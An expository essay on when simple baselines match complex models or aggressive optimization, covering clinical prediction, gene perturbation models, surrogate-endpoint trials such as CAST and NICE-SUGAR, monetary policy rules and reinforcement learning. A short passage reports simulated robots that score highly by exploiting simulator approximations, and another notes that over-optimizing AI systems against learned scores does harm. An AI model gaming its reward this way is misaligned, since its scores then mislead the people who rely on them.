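*Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (2026) shows how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases it was trained on. XGBoost, which builds decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, had an AUC of .999 on the training cases and .722 on the test cases. Logistic regression's AUC rose from .780 to .875. Models rarely do better on new cases than on training cases, so the .875 is probably partly due to an easy or lucky test set, but XGBoost was tested on the same cases.

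Later reviews mostly found no significant difference:

- *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) reports a pooled AUC of .75 for logistic regression and .76 for the best machine-learning models.
- Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction*, found a standardized difference of 0.01 for cancer survival. Cox regression is the usual weighted formula for the time until an event.
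- Nayebirad, in *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods*, reviewed procedures to open blocked heart arteries. Machine learning was ahead by .04 to .10 for early death, bleeding, kidney injury and major cardiac events, but none of these leads was statistically significant.
- Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, reviewed 90 studies. Machine learning had no significant advantage for premature birth or small babies, but it did for stillbirth (p = .03).

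The stillbirth result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes. Some of these reviews are also biased towards machine learning, because they use the best of several machine-learning models.

However, a difference that is not significant can still be real. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* makes this point about its own data from 78 patients. The study could reliably detect only AUC differences of about .031 or more, and the largest it observed was .015. The heart-artery results are also ambiguous. Leads of up to .10 would matter to patients if they were real, but most of the underlying studies were at high risk of bias, and Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning looked best in such studies.

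Machine-learning results also seem to vary more. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review, covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from clot removal. Regression models had AUCs between .78 and .87, while machine-learning models had almost the same average but ranged from .65 to .98. A hospital that cannot test a model on its own patients may reasonably prefer a regression model for its narrower range.

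AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave a model's AUC unchanged, but it could lead doctors to treat people who don't need it. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of the studies did not check whether predicted risks matched actual rates, so it remains unclear which kind of model gives more reliable risk estimates.

### Images, text and very large records

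Complex models have a clear advantage on medical images and text, according to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An expert can write into a formula that high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke, but a single pixel in a brain scan has no such fixed meaning, so the model has to learn which combinations of pixels matter. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded images and other data with very many variables, so their result does not apply to such data.

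Hu and colleagues also expect machine learning to do better on very large records with many measurements over time, where the effect of one measurement depends on others. Typical clinical tables are small and noisy, with a few predictors whose effects are roughly linear. A random forest may need more than 20 times as many events (patients with the rarer of the two outcomes) per predictor as logistic regression. The median study in the 2019 review had eight events per predictor. Random forests do better on other kinds of tables, as in Couronné and colleagues' comparison on general data sets.

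### The Fragile Families Challenge

A university dean once told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of .4 was hardly worth having, even if the admissions committee managed only .2. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the rest of a student's future could be predicted at all. A large competition later tested how well researchers could predict people's lives with far more data.

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, material hardship and eviction. They were given these outcomes for half the families to train on, so they had about six variables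 for every training case.

The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld, using

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the training average).

The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, close to the correlation Dawes got from three measures.

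The benchmark was a regression with four predictors chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries beat this benchmark only slightly, and many did worse. The best scores are also slightly too high, because the organizers used the same withheld families to pick the best of 160 entries and to score it.

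Overfitting may explain why many teams did worse than a model with four predictors, but not why the best teams barely beat it. The teams used very different methods, yet even the two most dissimilar sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Combining the entries barely helped, because they made the same errors on the same families. The data probably contained little more usable information about these outcomes, at least with only about 2,000 families to train on. Other data might allow better predictions, since the organizers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy.

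### Predicting what happens when a gene is altered

In biology, simple baselines have competed with much larger models. Researchers can raise or lower the activity of a gene in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form some 200 million pairs, too many to test, so a model that could predict the results would save a lot of work. Several groups have built models for this purpose by pretraining large neural networks on data from millions of cells.

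Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained in this way. They used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The additive baseline predicts each pair by

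activity(A and B) = activity(A) + activity(B) − activity(neither),

where activity is on a logarithmic scale. It has no fitted weights and ignores the pairs in the training data. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

None of the models found interactions, meaning pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their single effects, better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline does better than one would expect because in most interactions the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Predicting no change always means predicting an effect smaller than the sum, and the gap is largest where the single effects are strongest.

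Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that the models had never seen altered. No deep model consistently beat the average response to the genes in the training data. Nor did any consistently beat a linear model of the form

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b,

where b is that average response, G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P does the same for each altered gene, and W is a small table of fitted weights. The best method overall was this linear model with a P taken from experiments on another type of cell. Data from similar experiments therefore helped more than a larger model or general pretraining.

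The comparison was fairly careful. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, and when one group's correction made its model worse, they kept the better version. But they mostly used default settings, limited some of the training to three days, and had only four data sets, all from cancer cells. Other groups reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at the drug company Pfizer, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

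### Does the result depend on the score?

The main reply is that the usual scores favour uninformative predictions. Suppose that altering a gene changes 20 of 1,000 other genes by 1 unit each, and that each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Predicting no change gives an expected total squared error of 20 + 40 = 60. Using the results of a repeat experiment as the prediction gives 80, a worse score, because both sets of measurements contain noise. For the 20 affected genes alone, the repeat has an error of 1.6 and the no-change prediction 20.8.

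*Diversity by Design* (2025) therefore proposes giving more weight to the genes that each alteration affects most. Miller and colleagues used the same idea in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested 13 scores on 14 data sets to see whether each score separates good predictions, such as a repeat of the experiment, from uninformative ones. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the no-change, average and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one.

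Scores based on the correlation between predicted and actual changes have a related problem. Cells often share a general response whichever gene was altered, so a model that predicts only this shared response gets a good score. *Systema* examines this problem and reports that simple averages did about as well as established deep models on ten data sets.

These criticisms weaken the case for the average much more than the case for addition. With half as much noise in the example, the repeat would win by 20 to 30 even on the ordinary score, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly scored highly active genes, which are less noisy. When they scored the gene pairs on only the most affected genes, the additive baseline still won. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) also points out a weakness of weighted scores. A score limited to the most affected genes contains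 no negative examples, so a model can predict false changes in other genes without penalty.

Newer models have made some progress. *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* (Zhu and Jerby, 2025) introduced a model that consistently beat two of the deep models from the earlier tests. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 scores. PerturbNet was clearly the best at identifying which genes would change, with an average overlap of 0.56 between its lists and the true ones. It predicts a population of varied cells, while many other models predict something close to an average cell. But for pairs of genes, addition and linear models often still performed best when the training data included at least one of the two genes.

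All the methods that Li and colleagues tested had trouble identifying the affected genes in a new type of cell. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models did not consistently beat linear baselines on broad trends, and that effects specific to one alteration remained hard to predict. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes an open competition on this task with a hidden test, and also identifies new cell types as the hardest setting.

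Gene activity is a proxy for what most biologists want to know. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted. A model or a simple sum could be mediocre at predicting the activity of 1,000 genes and still be useful for predicting these outcomes.

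## When does steering harder toward a target do harm?

Steering harder toward a target does harm when the side effects of the extra effort outweigh the benefit of getting closer, or when the measured quantity never caused the outcome. Doctors face this risk whenever they hope to prevent deaths by controlling a measurement such as blood sugar, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still be a bad target. If a treatment changes the surrogate by Δx, the change in a patient's risk of death is roughly

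b · Δx + s,

where b is the surrogate's own effect on risk and s is the effect of everything else the treatment does. Comparing untreated patients shows how risk varies with x, but patients with a high x may also be sicker in other ways, so the comparison can misjudge b. It says nothing about s. A randomized trial that counts deaths measures the total.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

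After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), begun in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats prevent these deaths. Its patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

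The researchers randomized patients only after a drug had suppressed their extra heartbeats, so the proxy had improved in everyone they compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, the problem the drugs were meant to prevent. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes these deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts, which made the drugs dangerous. The extra beats may also have been a sign of heart damage and not a cause of death, but CAST cannot separate the two explanations. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because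 of higher mortality. All three drugs block the heart's sodium channels, so they may share a side effect.

### Intensive blood-sugar lowering in diabetes

Doctors track long-term blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of a blood protein that has sugar attached. An earlier British study found the lowest risk of complications in patients with HbA1c below 6%. According to *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control*, this finding reinforced a strategy of "the lower, the better".

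The ACCORD trial tested that strategy on 10,251 North Americans with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The intensive group aimed for HbA1c below 6%, and the other group aimed for 7.0–7.9%. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that HbA1c in the intensive group fell from an average of 8.3% to 6.4%, so the proxy clearly improved. But 257 patients in that group died, compared with 203 in the other, and the organizers stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* reports a combined total of 352 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in the intensive group and 371 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

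Nobody has established why more patients died. Hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar) and weight gain of more than 10 kg were both more common with intensive treatment. But NEJM Journal Watch notes that hypoglycemia accounted for few of the deaths, and that the excess occurred only among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that, among patients who had severe hypoglycemia, yearly mortality was higher in the standard group. These findings suggest that the harm came from pushing treatment harder in patients who responded poorly to it. The evidence is weak, because these comparisons group patients by what happened after treatment began and so lose the protection of randomization.

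Chance may also explain part of the excess. The p-value was .04, and a trial that stops because a difference looks large tends to overestimate that difference, for the same reason that the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than expected. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis that adjusts for patients who switched treatments, reports a benefit. But the original comparison is more relevant to a doctor choosing a target, because the switching was part of what happened when doctors aimed below 6%.

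The evidence is better for less ambitious targets. According to *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes*, bringing HbA1c below 7% reduces damage to small blood vessels, and also reduces cardiovascular disease after about ten years if patients start soon after diagnosis. Similarly, researchers who train AI systems against learned scores find that moderate optimization helps and further optimization does harm.

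### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Critically ill patients often develop high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001, a trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital in Leuven, Belgium, found that insulin treatment aiming for 80–110 mg/dL reduced deaths. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how professional bodies soon recommended tight blood sugar control and a US programme made it a measure of hospital quality.

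The NICE-SUGAR trial (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*) tested a nearly identical target in 42 hospitals. It assigned 6,104 patients to a target of 81–108 mg/dL or to a milder rule, under which staff gave insulin only when glucose exceeded 180, then reduced and stopped it once glucose fell below 144. According to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, the milder rule almost exactly matched ordinary care in those countries, where most of the patients were.

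Average glucose was 115 under tight control and 144 under the milder rule. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5%) died under tight control, compared with 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) under the milder rule. Severe hypoglycemia, meaning glucose of 40 or below, affected 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% under the milder rule.

Hypoglycemia is the main suspect here. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* reports death rates of 23.5% for NICE-SUGAR patients with no hypoglycemia, 28.5% for those with moderate episodes and 35.4% for those with severe ones. Moderate episodes affected about 74% of the tight-control group and 16% of the other group. If hypoglycemia caused all of the differences in death rates, it would add

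0.58 × 5.0 + 0.063 × 11.9 = 3.7 percentage points

to mortality under tight control, more than the 2.6 points observed. But the sickest patients are also the most prone to low blood sugar. *Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients* found that severe hypoglycemia was strongly associated with death even in patients who had received no insulin. In those patients the treatment cannot be to blame, so some of the association must reflect the underlying illness.

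A tight target also leaves little room for error. Suppose a patient's glucose readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL. About one reading in 700 falls below 70 if the average is 145, but about one in six does if the average is 95. Halving the standard deviation reduces the rate at the lower average to one in 44, so the safety of a low target depends on how precisely staff can control glucose.

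### Does better control make the tight target safe?

The TGC-fast trial tested tight control with more precise methods. Staff measured glucose in arterial blood, and software recommended the insulin dose. In an earlier trial, *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, the software had kept glucose closer to the target than trained nurses had. Patients in the comparison group received insulin only if their glucose exceeded 215 mg/dL.

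*Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, by Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues, found no effect of tight control on deaths or on the time patients needed intensive care among 9,230 patients. Mortality at 90 days was 10.5% with tight control and 10.1% without, and severe hypoglycemia was rare in both groups (1.0% and 0.7%). Severe kidney injury and one kind of liver problem seemed less common with tight control. The result fits the idea that imprecise control caused the harm in NICE-SUGAR, but doesn't prove it, because this trial's patients were much less likely to die than those in NICE-SUGAR and its comparison group had a looser rule.

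Better control did not restore the benefit seen in Leuven either. *Protective nutrition strategy in the acute phase of critical illness* suggests that feeding explains the difference. The Leuven hospital fed patients through a vein early in their illness, which raised their blood sugar, so tight control may have protected them from the effects of overfeeding. TGC-fast withheld this early feeding, as is now standard. Much the same target reduced deaths in 2001, increased them in 2009 and had no effect on them in 2023.

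The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards recommend a blood glucose range of 140–180 mg/dL for most critically ill patients who need insulin. Outside intensive care, they recommend an HbA1c below 7% for many adults with diabetes, with looser goals for those at greater risk from treatment.

### Why did tighter blood-pressure targets work?

Two large trials found that lower blood-pressure targets reduced major cardiovascular events. SPRINT (2015) assigned 9,361 Americans at high cardiovascular risk, none of them diabetic, to a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 120 or below 140 mm Hg. The lower-target group had 243 major cardiovascular events and 155 deaths, compared with 319 and 210 in the higher-target group. BPROAD (2024) tested the same targets in 12,821 Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes. It recorded 393 events in the lower-target group and 492 in the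 higher-target group, with no clear difference in deaths. Side effects of the lower target included more episodes of low blood pressure in both trials and more acute kidney injury in SPRINT.

ACCORD had also tested these blood-pressure targets, on 4,733 of its patients. The estimated effect of intensive control was a 12% reduction in cardiovascular disease, with a confidence interval from a 27% reduction to a 6% increase. *Significantly Increased Risk of All-Cause Mortality Among Type 2 Diabetes Patients* reports this as no reduction, but the interval includes BPROAD's 21% reduction, so ACCORD was probably too small to detect the benefit.

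Guidelines have since moved toward lower targets. The 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure recommends a systolic pressure below 130 for adults at increased cardiovascular risk and encourages reaching 120. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline recommends 120–129 for most treated adults who can tolerate it.

Some of the difference between the winning and losing targets was visible in advance. Decades of randomized trials had shown that several kinds of blood-pressure drug prevent strokes and heart attacks. Since those drugs have different side effects, the benefit probably comes from lower pressure itself. The CAST drugs had no comparable record, and by 1985 safety data had already linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The amount of extra treatment also differed. SPRINT's lower target took about one more drug per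 patient, while NICE-SUGAR's tight control raised the average insulin dose from 17 to 50 units a day.

But these signs would not have reliably predicted the trial results. Tight glucose control had already reduced deaths in a randomized trial, which is better evidence than most targets have. A careful doctor in 2005 could reasonably have expected NICE-SUGAR to succeed, and after ACCORD might have expected SPRINT to fail. The clearest warning was probably the narrow margin between the glucose target and dangerously low levels, because doctors could estimate it without waiting for mortality results.

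### Interest rates set by rule or by optimal control

Central banks also steer toward targets, using interest rates to keep inflation and unemployment stable. They cannot run randomized trials, so economists compare policies in mathematical models of the economy. A simple policy uses a rule such as

i = ρ · i₋₁ + (1 − ρ) · π + α · π + β · y,

where i is the interest rate, i₋₁ is the previous quarter's rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, the percentage by which production exceeds its normal level. This version leaves out constants. The coefficients α and β set how strongly the bank reacts, and ρ sets how closely it follows its previous rate. If ρ is 0 and α is 0.5, a one-point rise in inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. The economist John Taylor proposed a rule of this kind in 1993.

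An optimal-control policy starts instead from a loss to minimize, such as

L = Var(π) + λ · Var(y) + φ · Var(Δi),

where Var is the variance over time, Δi is the change in the interest rate, and λ and φ say how much the bank cares about stable output and stable interest rates. The bank then calculates which policy, out of all possible policies, gives the smallest L in its model.

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, computed such policies for three models of the US economy and tested each policy in all three. Prices and spending depend on what people expect to happen in one model, only on the past in another, and on both in the third. The table shows how much each policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss in each model, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. For scale, the loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s.

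| Policy | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the forward-looking model | 0% | 84% | unstable |
| Optimal for the mixed model | 144% | 0% | 68% |
| Optimal for the backward-looking model | 49% | 32% | 0% |
| Simple rule tuned to the forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Simple rule tuned to the mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Simple rule tuned to the backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
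| Simple rule tuned to all three models | 26% | 15% | 12% |

The simple rules tuned to one model were about as fragile as the optimal policies, so simplicity alone did not protect them. The rule tuned to the forward-looking model has a ρ of about 1.5, so any rise in interest rates tends to build on itself. In that model, people foresee the coming increases and cut spending at once, so rates never have to climb far. In the backward-looking model, people don't react until much later, and the swings keep growing.

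The last rule in the table, which minimizes the average loss across the three models, did well in all of them. Doubling its coefficients from three to six barely improved the result, because extra coefficients mostly help to fit the details of one model. In five further models, its loss was between 5% and 52% above the minimum. Levin and Williams still optimized this rule, but over a wider range of possibilities. They also tried minimizing the worst loss across the three models, which is cautious in the same way as an investor moving toward equal weights. That rule did much worse in the backward-looking model, at 89% above the minimum, because the mixed model's higher losses dominated the calculation.

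A policy that is optimal in one model is not always poor in the others. The optimal policy for the backward-looking model produced a loss at most 49% above the minimum in any model. Levin and Williams explain such differences by "fault tolerance", which is how slowly the loss rises as a policy moves away from the best one. Tolerance depends on the bank's goals as well as on the economy. When Levin and Williams set λ to 0, so that output no longer mattered, no simple rule did well in all three models.

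How robust a rule appears also depends on which models economists have tested it in. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, found that rules with ρ equal to 1 did well in four models, while more complicated rules tuned to one model typically did poorly in the others. But rules with ρ equal to 1 usually cause instability in the backward-looking model, which was not among the four.

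### What if the public has to learn how the economy works?

Orphanides and Williams (2008), in *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, changed only one assumption of their model. The optimal policy assumes that people understand the economy and the bank's policy perfectly. In the alternative, people forecast from past data and update their forecasting formula every quarter, giving recent data more weight. Orphanides and Williams compared the optimal policy with a simple rule that changes the interest rate by

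1.05 × (expected inflation − target) − 1.39 × (unemployment − its normal rate).

When people understood everything, the optimal policy had a loss of 6.65 and the simple rule 6.97. When people learned at a plausible speed, the optimal policy's loss rose to 13.39 and the simple rule's to 9.78. Nearly all of the gap came from inflation, whose standard deviation rose from 1.84 to 2.75 points under the optimal policy but only from 1.88 to 1.99 under the simple rule. After inflation jumps by 1.3 points, the optimal policy raises interest rates by only about 0.3 points, because it relies on people trusting that inflation will come back down. But people who learn from experience see high inflation persist and start to expect more of it.

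Orphanides and Williams had tuned the simple rule's two coefficients under the same mistaken assumption, so the tuning gave it no advantage. The rule did have the advantage of responding directly to the public's inflation forecasts, while the optimal policy responds only to past inflation, unemployment and interest rates. But replacing the public's forecasts with the bank's own average of three forecasts hardly changed the result. Earlier research co-written by Williams had also selected the rule's form because it did well in several models.

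The case for optimal control is that it works best when the model is right, and that economists can correct some of its weaknesses. Orphanides and Williams recomputed the policy as if the bank cared much less about stable unemployment and interest rates than it really did. This cut the loss under learning from 13.39 to 10.23, still slightly worse than the simple rule. They later studied the high inflation of the 1960s and 1970s in *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* (2009). They found that optimal control would have kept prices and the economy stable if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had had excellent information about how the economy worked.

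In the 2008 figures, the simple rule adds 0.32 to the loss if people understand the economy perfectly and reduces it by 3.61 if they learn at the plausible speed. If those are the only two possibilities and a bank is unsure which is true, the simple rule is the better choice whenever the chance that people are learning exceeds about 8%.

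## Do trained policies and elaborate search beat simple methods in machine learning?

Trained policies and elaborate search programs usually beat an untuned starting point, but much simpler methods often do about as well for the same budget. Machine learning is a good field for testing this because researchers can generate new test cases at will and rerun a method many times.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action based on what it observes. Training usually starts with a policy that acts nearly at random. The training program runs the policy, records the reward it earns, and adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. It may repeat this cycle over hundreds of millions of actions.

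### How policies memorize their training levels

For a long time, researchers tended to test a policy on the same game levels they had trained it on. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this can be. Its agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes, where the highest possible reward was 2.1. In the easiest type of maze, agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes all earned 2.1 on their training mazes. On new mazes from the same generator, they earned −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, respectively.

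Zhang and colleagues also made each object in the training mazes good or bad at random, so that an agent could succeed only by memorizing each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still earned 2.0 on them, but about −0.1 on ordinary new mazes.

One common safeguard was to add randomness to the test, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. This exposes programs such as Brute, which searches for a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen and had once beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. But Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks that had memorized their training mazes still scored well with the added randomness, and that the memorization showed when the networks were tested on new levels.

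*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how many levels an agent needs to generalize. It introduced CoinRun, a game with a practically unlimited supply of levels in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new | Deeper, training | Deeper, new |
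|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent that solves 99% of its training levels but only 67% of new ones performs worse than its training score suggests, yet it may still beat any simple rule. New levels are also an easier test than opponents trained to exploit a policy's weaknesses.

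### What reduces the gap?

Training on more levels helped most reliably, but the number needed varies by game. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues' agents trained on 16,000 mazes and solved 99% of them, but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed with around 128,000 training mazes.

With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. They penalized large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, covered random patches of the picture, and rescaled the signals between layers. Each remedy helped, but combining three was only slightly better than using one, so they probably address similar causes. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarding it for varying its actions helped more. Zhang and colleagues got little benefit from randomness in their mazes, and Cobbe and colleagues expect its effect to differ between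 games.

Larger networks did at least as well as smaller ones. In CoinRun, a network deeper and wider than those in the table did even better. Zhang and colleagues found that their largest network could memorize more random mazes than a smaller one of the same design, yet did at least as well on ordinary new mazes. Performance seemed to depend on whether the network's design suited the task. After training on 1,000 mazes, networks that process every part of the picture in the same way earned 2.0 on new mazes, while networks without this feature earned 1.6. An object in these mazes has the same value wherever it is, so the design built in knowledge that the other networks had to learn from data.

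Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found a different failure to generalize in a language model that suggests improvements to software. They trained the model on records of past code changes, then used reinforcement learning to raise a score from a "verifier", a second model that predicts which ideas will work. The score rose on the training task but fell slightly on other tasks. The model's wording stayed varied, but its ideas came from fewer and fewer families of methods.

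A more accurate verifier made this concentration worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family rose from 49% to 62.5%. If one family earns more reward on average, each round of training makes it more common, and an accurate verifier preserves that family's lead. Zou and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for families that usually score well, but exempt the best idea in each family.

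The trained model still had a large advantage on the company's own product-recommendation system. In real tests, 69% of its first suggestions succeeded, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for the best general-purpose language model. Correcting for concentration reduced that lead by only one point. The model had learned from past changes to the kind of system it was advising on, which probably matters more than the reinforcement learning.

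### Random search over linear policies

Simulated robots provide a direct contest between elaborate training and a simple rival. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), each command to a robot's joints is just a weighted sum of its measurements, such as positions and speeds. The training program nudges the weights θ in a random direction δ, simulates the robot with the nudge added and with it subtracted, and moves the weights toward the better result:

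θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ [r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ)] · δ,

where r is the reward, ν the size of the nudge, α the step size and N the number of directions tried. Mania and colleagues added three refinements. They adjusted the steps for how much rewards varied, put the measurements on a common scale and, on some tasks, ignored the least promising directions.

The table compares the rewards with approximate figures for PPO and SAC, two widely used methods that train neural networks.

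| Simulated robot | Simulation steps | Random search | Neural-network method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 110 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| Half-cheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
| Walker | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 (SAC) |
| Walker | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| Half-cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
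| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

Random search won five of the eight comparisons. Its largest loss was on the half-cheetah task after 10 million steps, where SAC's reward was more than twice as high. This may be because a linear policy is too simple to benefit from so much experience.

Mania and colleagues chose the settings for random search using the same three runs they reported, which makes the method look better than it is. They then repeated the training 100 times with new random seeds. About 70% of runs succeeded for each robot except the walker, for which only 20% did. Nobody had tested the rival methods as thoroughly, so their failure rates were unknown.

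Random search is also a form of optimization, so its success is evidence only against elaborate training on these tasks, not against training itself. A true default would be to stand still, which earns the simulated humanoid almost 5,000 points in a full trial of 1,000 steps, because it gets a bonus of 5 points for every step in which it doesn't fall. An earlier study had set the threshold for success at 2,500. Mania and colleagues raised it to 6,000 and left out the bonus during training, and their best policies earned over 11,500.

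Even those scores are weak evidence of real walking ability. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht concludes that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning a reasonable way to walk.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning from fixed data?

Sometimes, as in medicine, a policy can't be trained by trial and error and must be learned from a fixed record of past decisions. The simple approach is imitation, which trains the policy to do what the people in the record did. Reinforcement learning from fixed data instead uses the record to estimate the value of each action, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

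Suppose a record contains 1,000 decisions made by skilled people in the same situation, with eleven possible actions. One action has a true value of 1 and the others 0, and each recorded reward has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The people chose the good action 990 times and each of the others once. Imitating them yields 0.99 on average, while choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward yields only about 0.18. The gap is an example of the optimizer's curse with uneven noise, because each bad action was tried only once and the highest of their ten recorded rewards exceeds 1 about 82% of the time.

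Now suppose the people chose at random, so the record contains about 91 examples of each action. The averages are then accurate to about 0.1, and the good action almost certainly has the highest one. Reinforcement learning scores nearly 1, while imitation scores only 0.09.

Imitation therefore does well when the recorded behaviour is good but rarely varies, while reinforcement learning does well when the behaviour is mediocre and the record covers the alternatives. A more careful version of reinforcement learning can do well in both cases. In this example, a version that ignores any action with fewer than ten recorded results would be worth about 1 in each.

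Tasks with many steps create problems for both imitation and reinforcement learning. An imitator that makes a small mistake may reach a situation missing from the record and have nothing to copy. Reinforcement learning can combine a good start from one recorded attempt with a good finish from another, but it has more values to estimate, and an error in one can distort the others.

### Can an untuned language model solve more problems?

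Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 or 0 after checking the final answer or running tests on the code. An exact check is less prone to the scoring errors of a learned reward model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the untuned models they started from. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is

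1 − (1 − p)^k.

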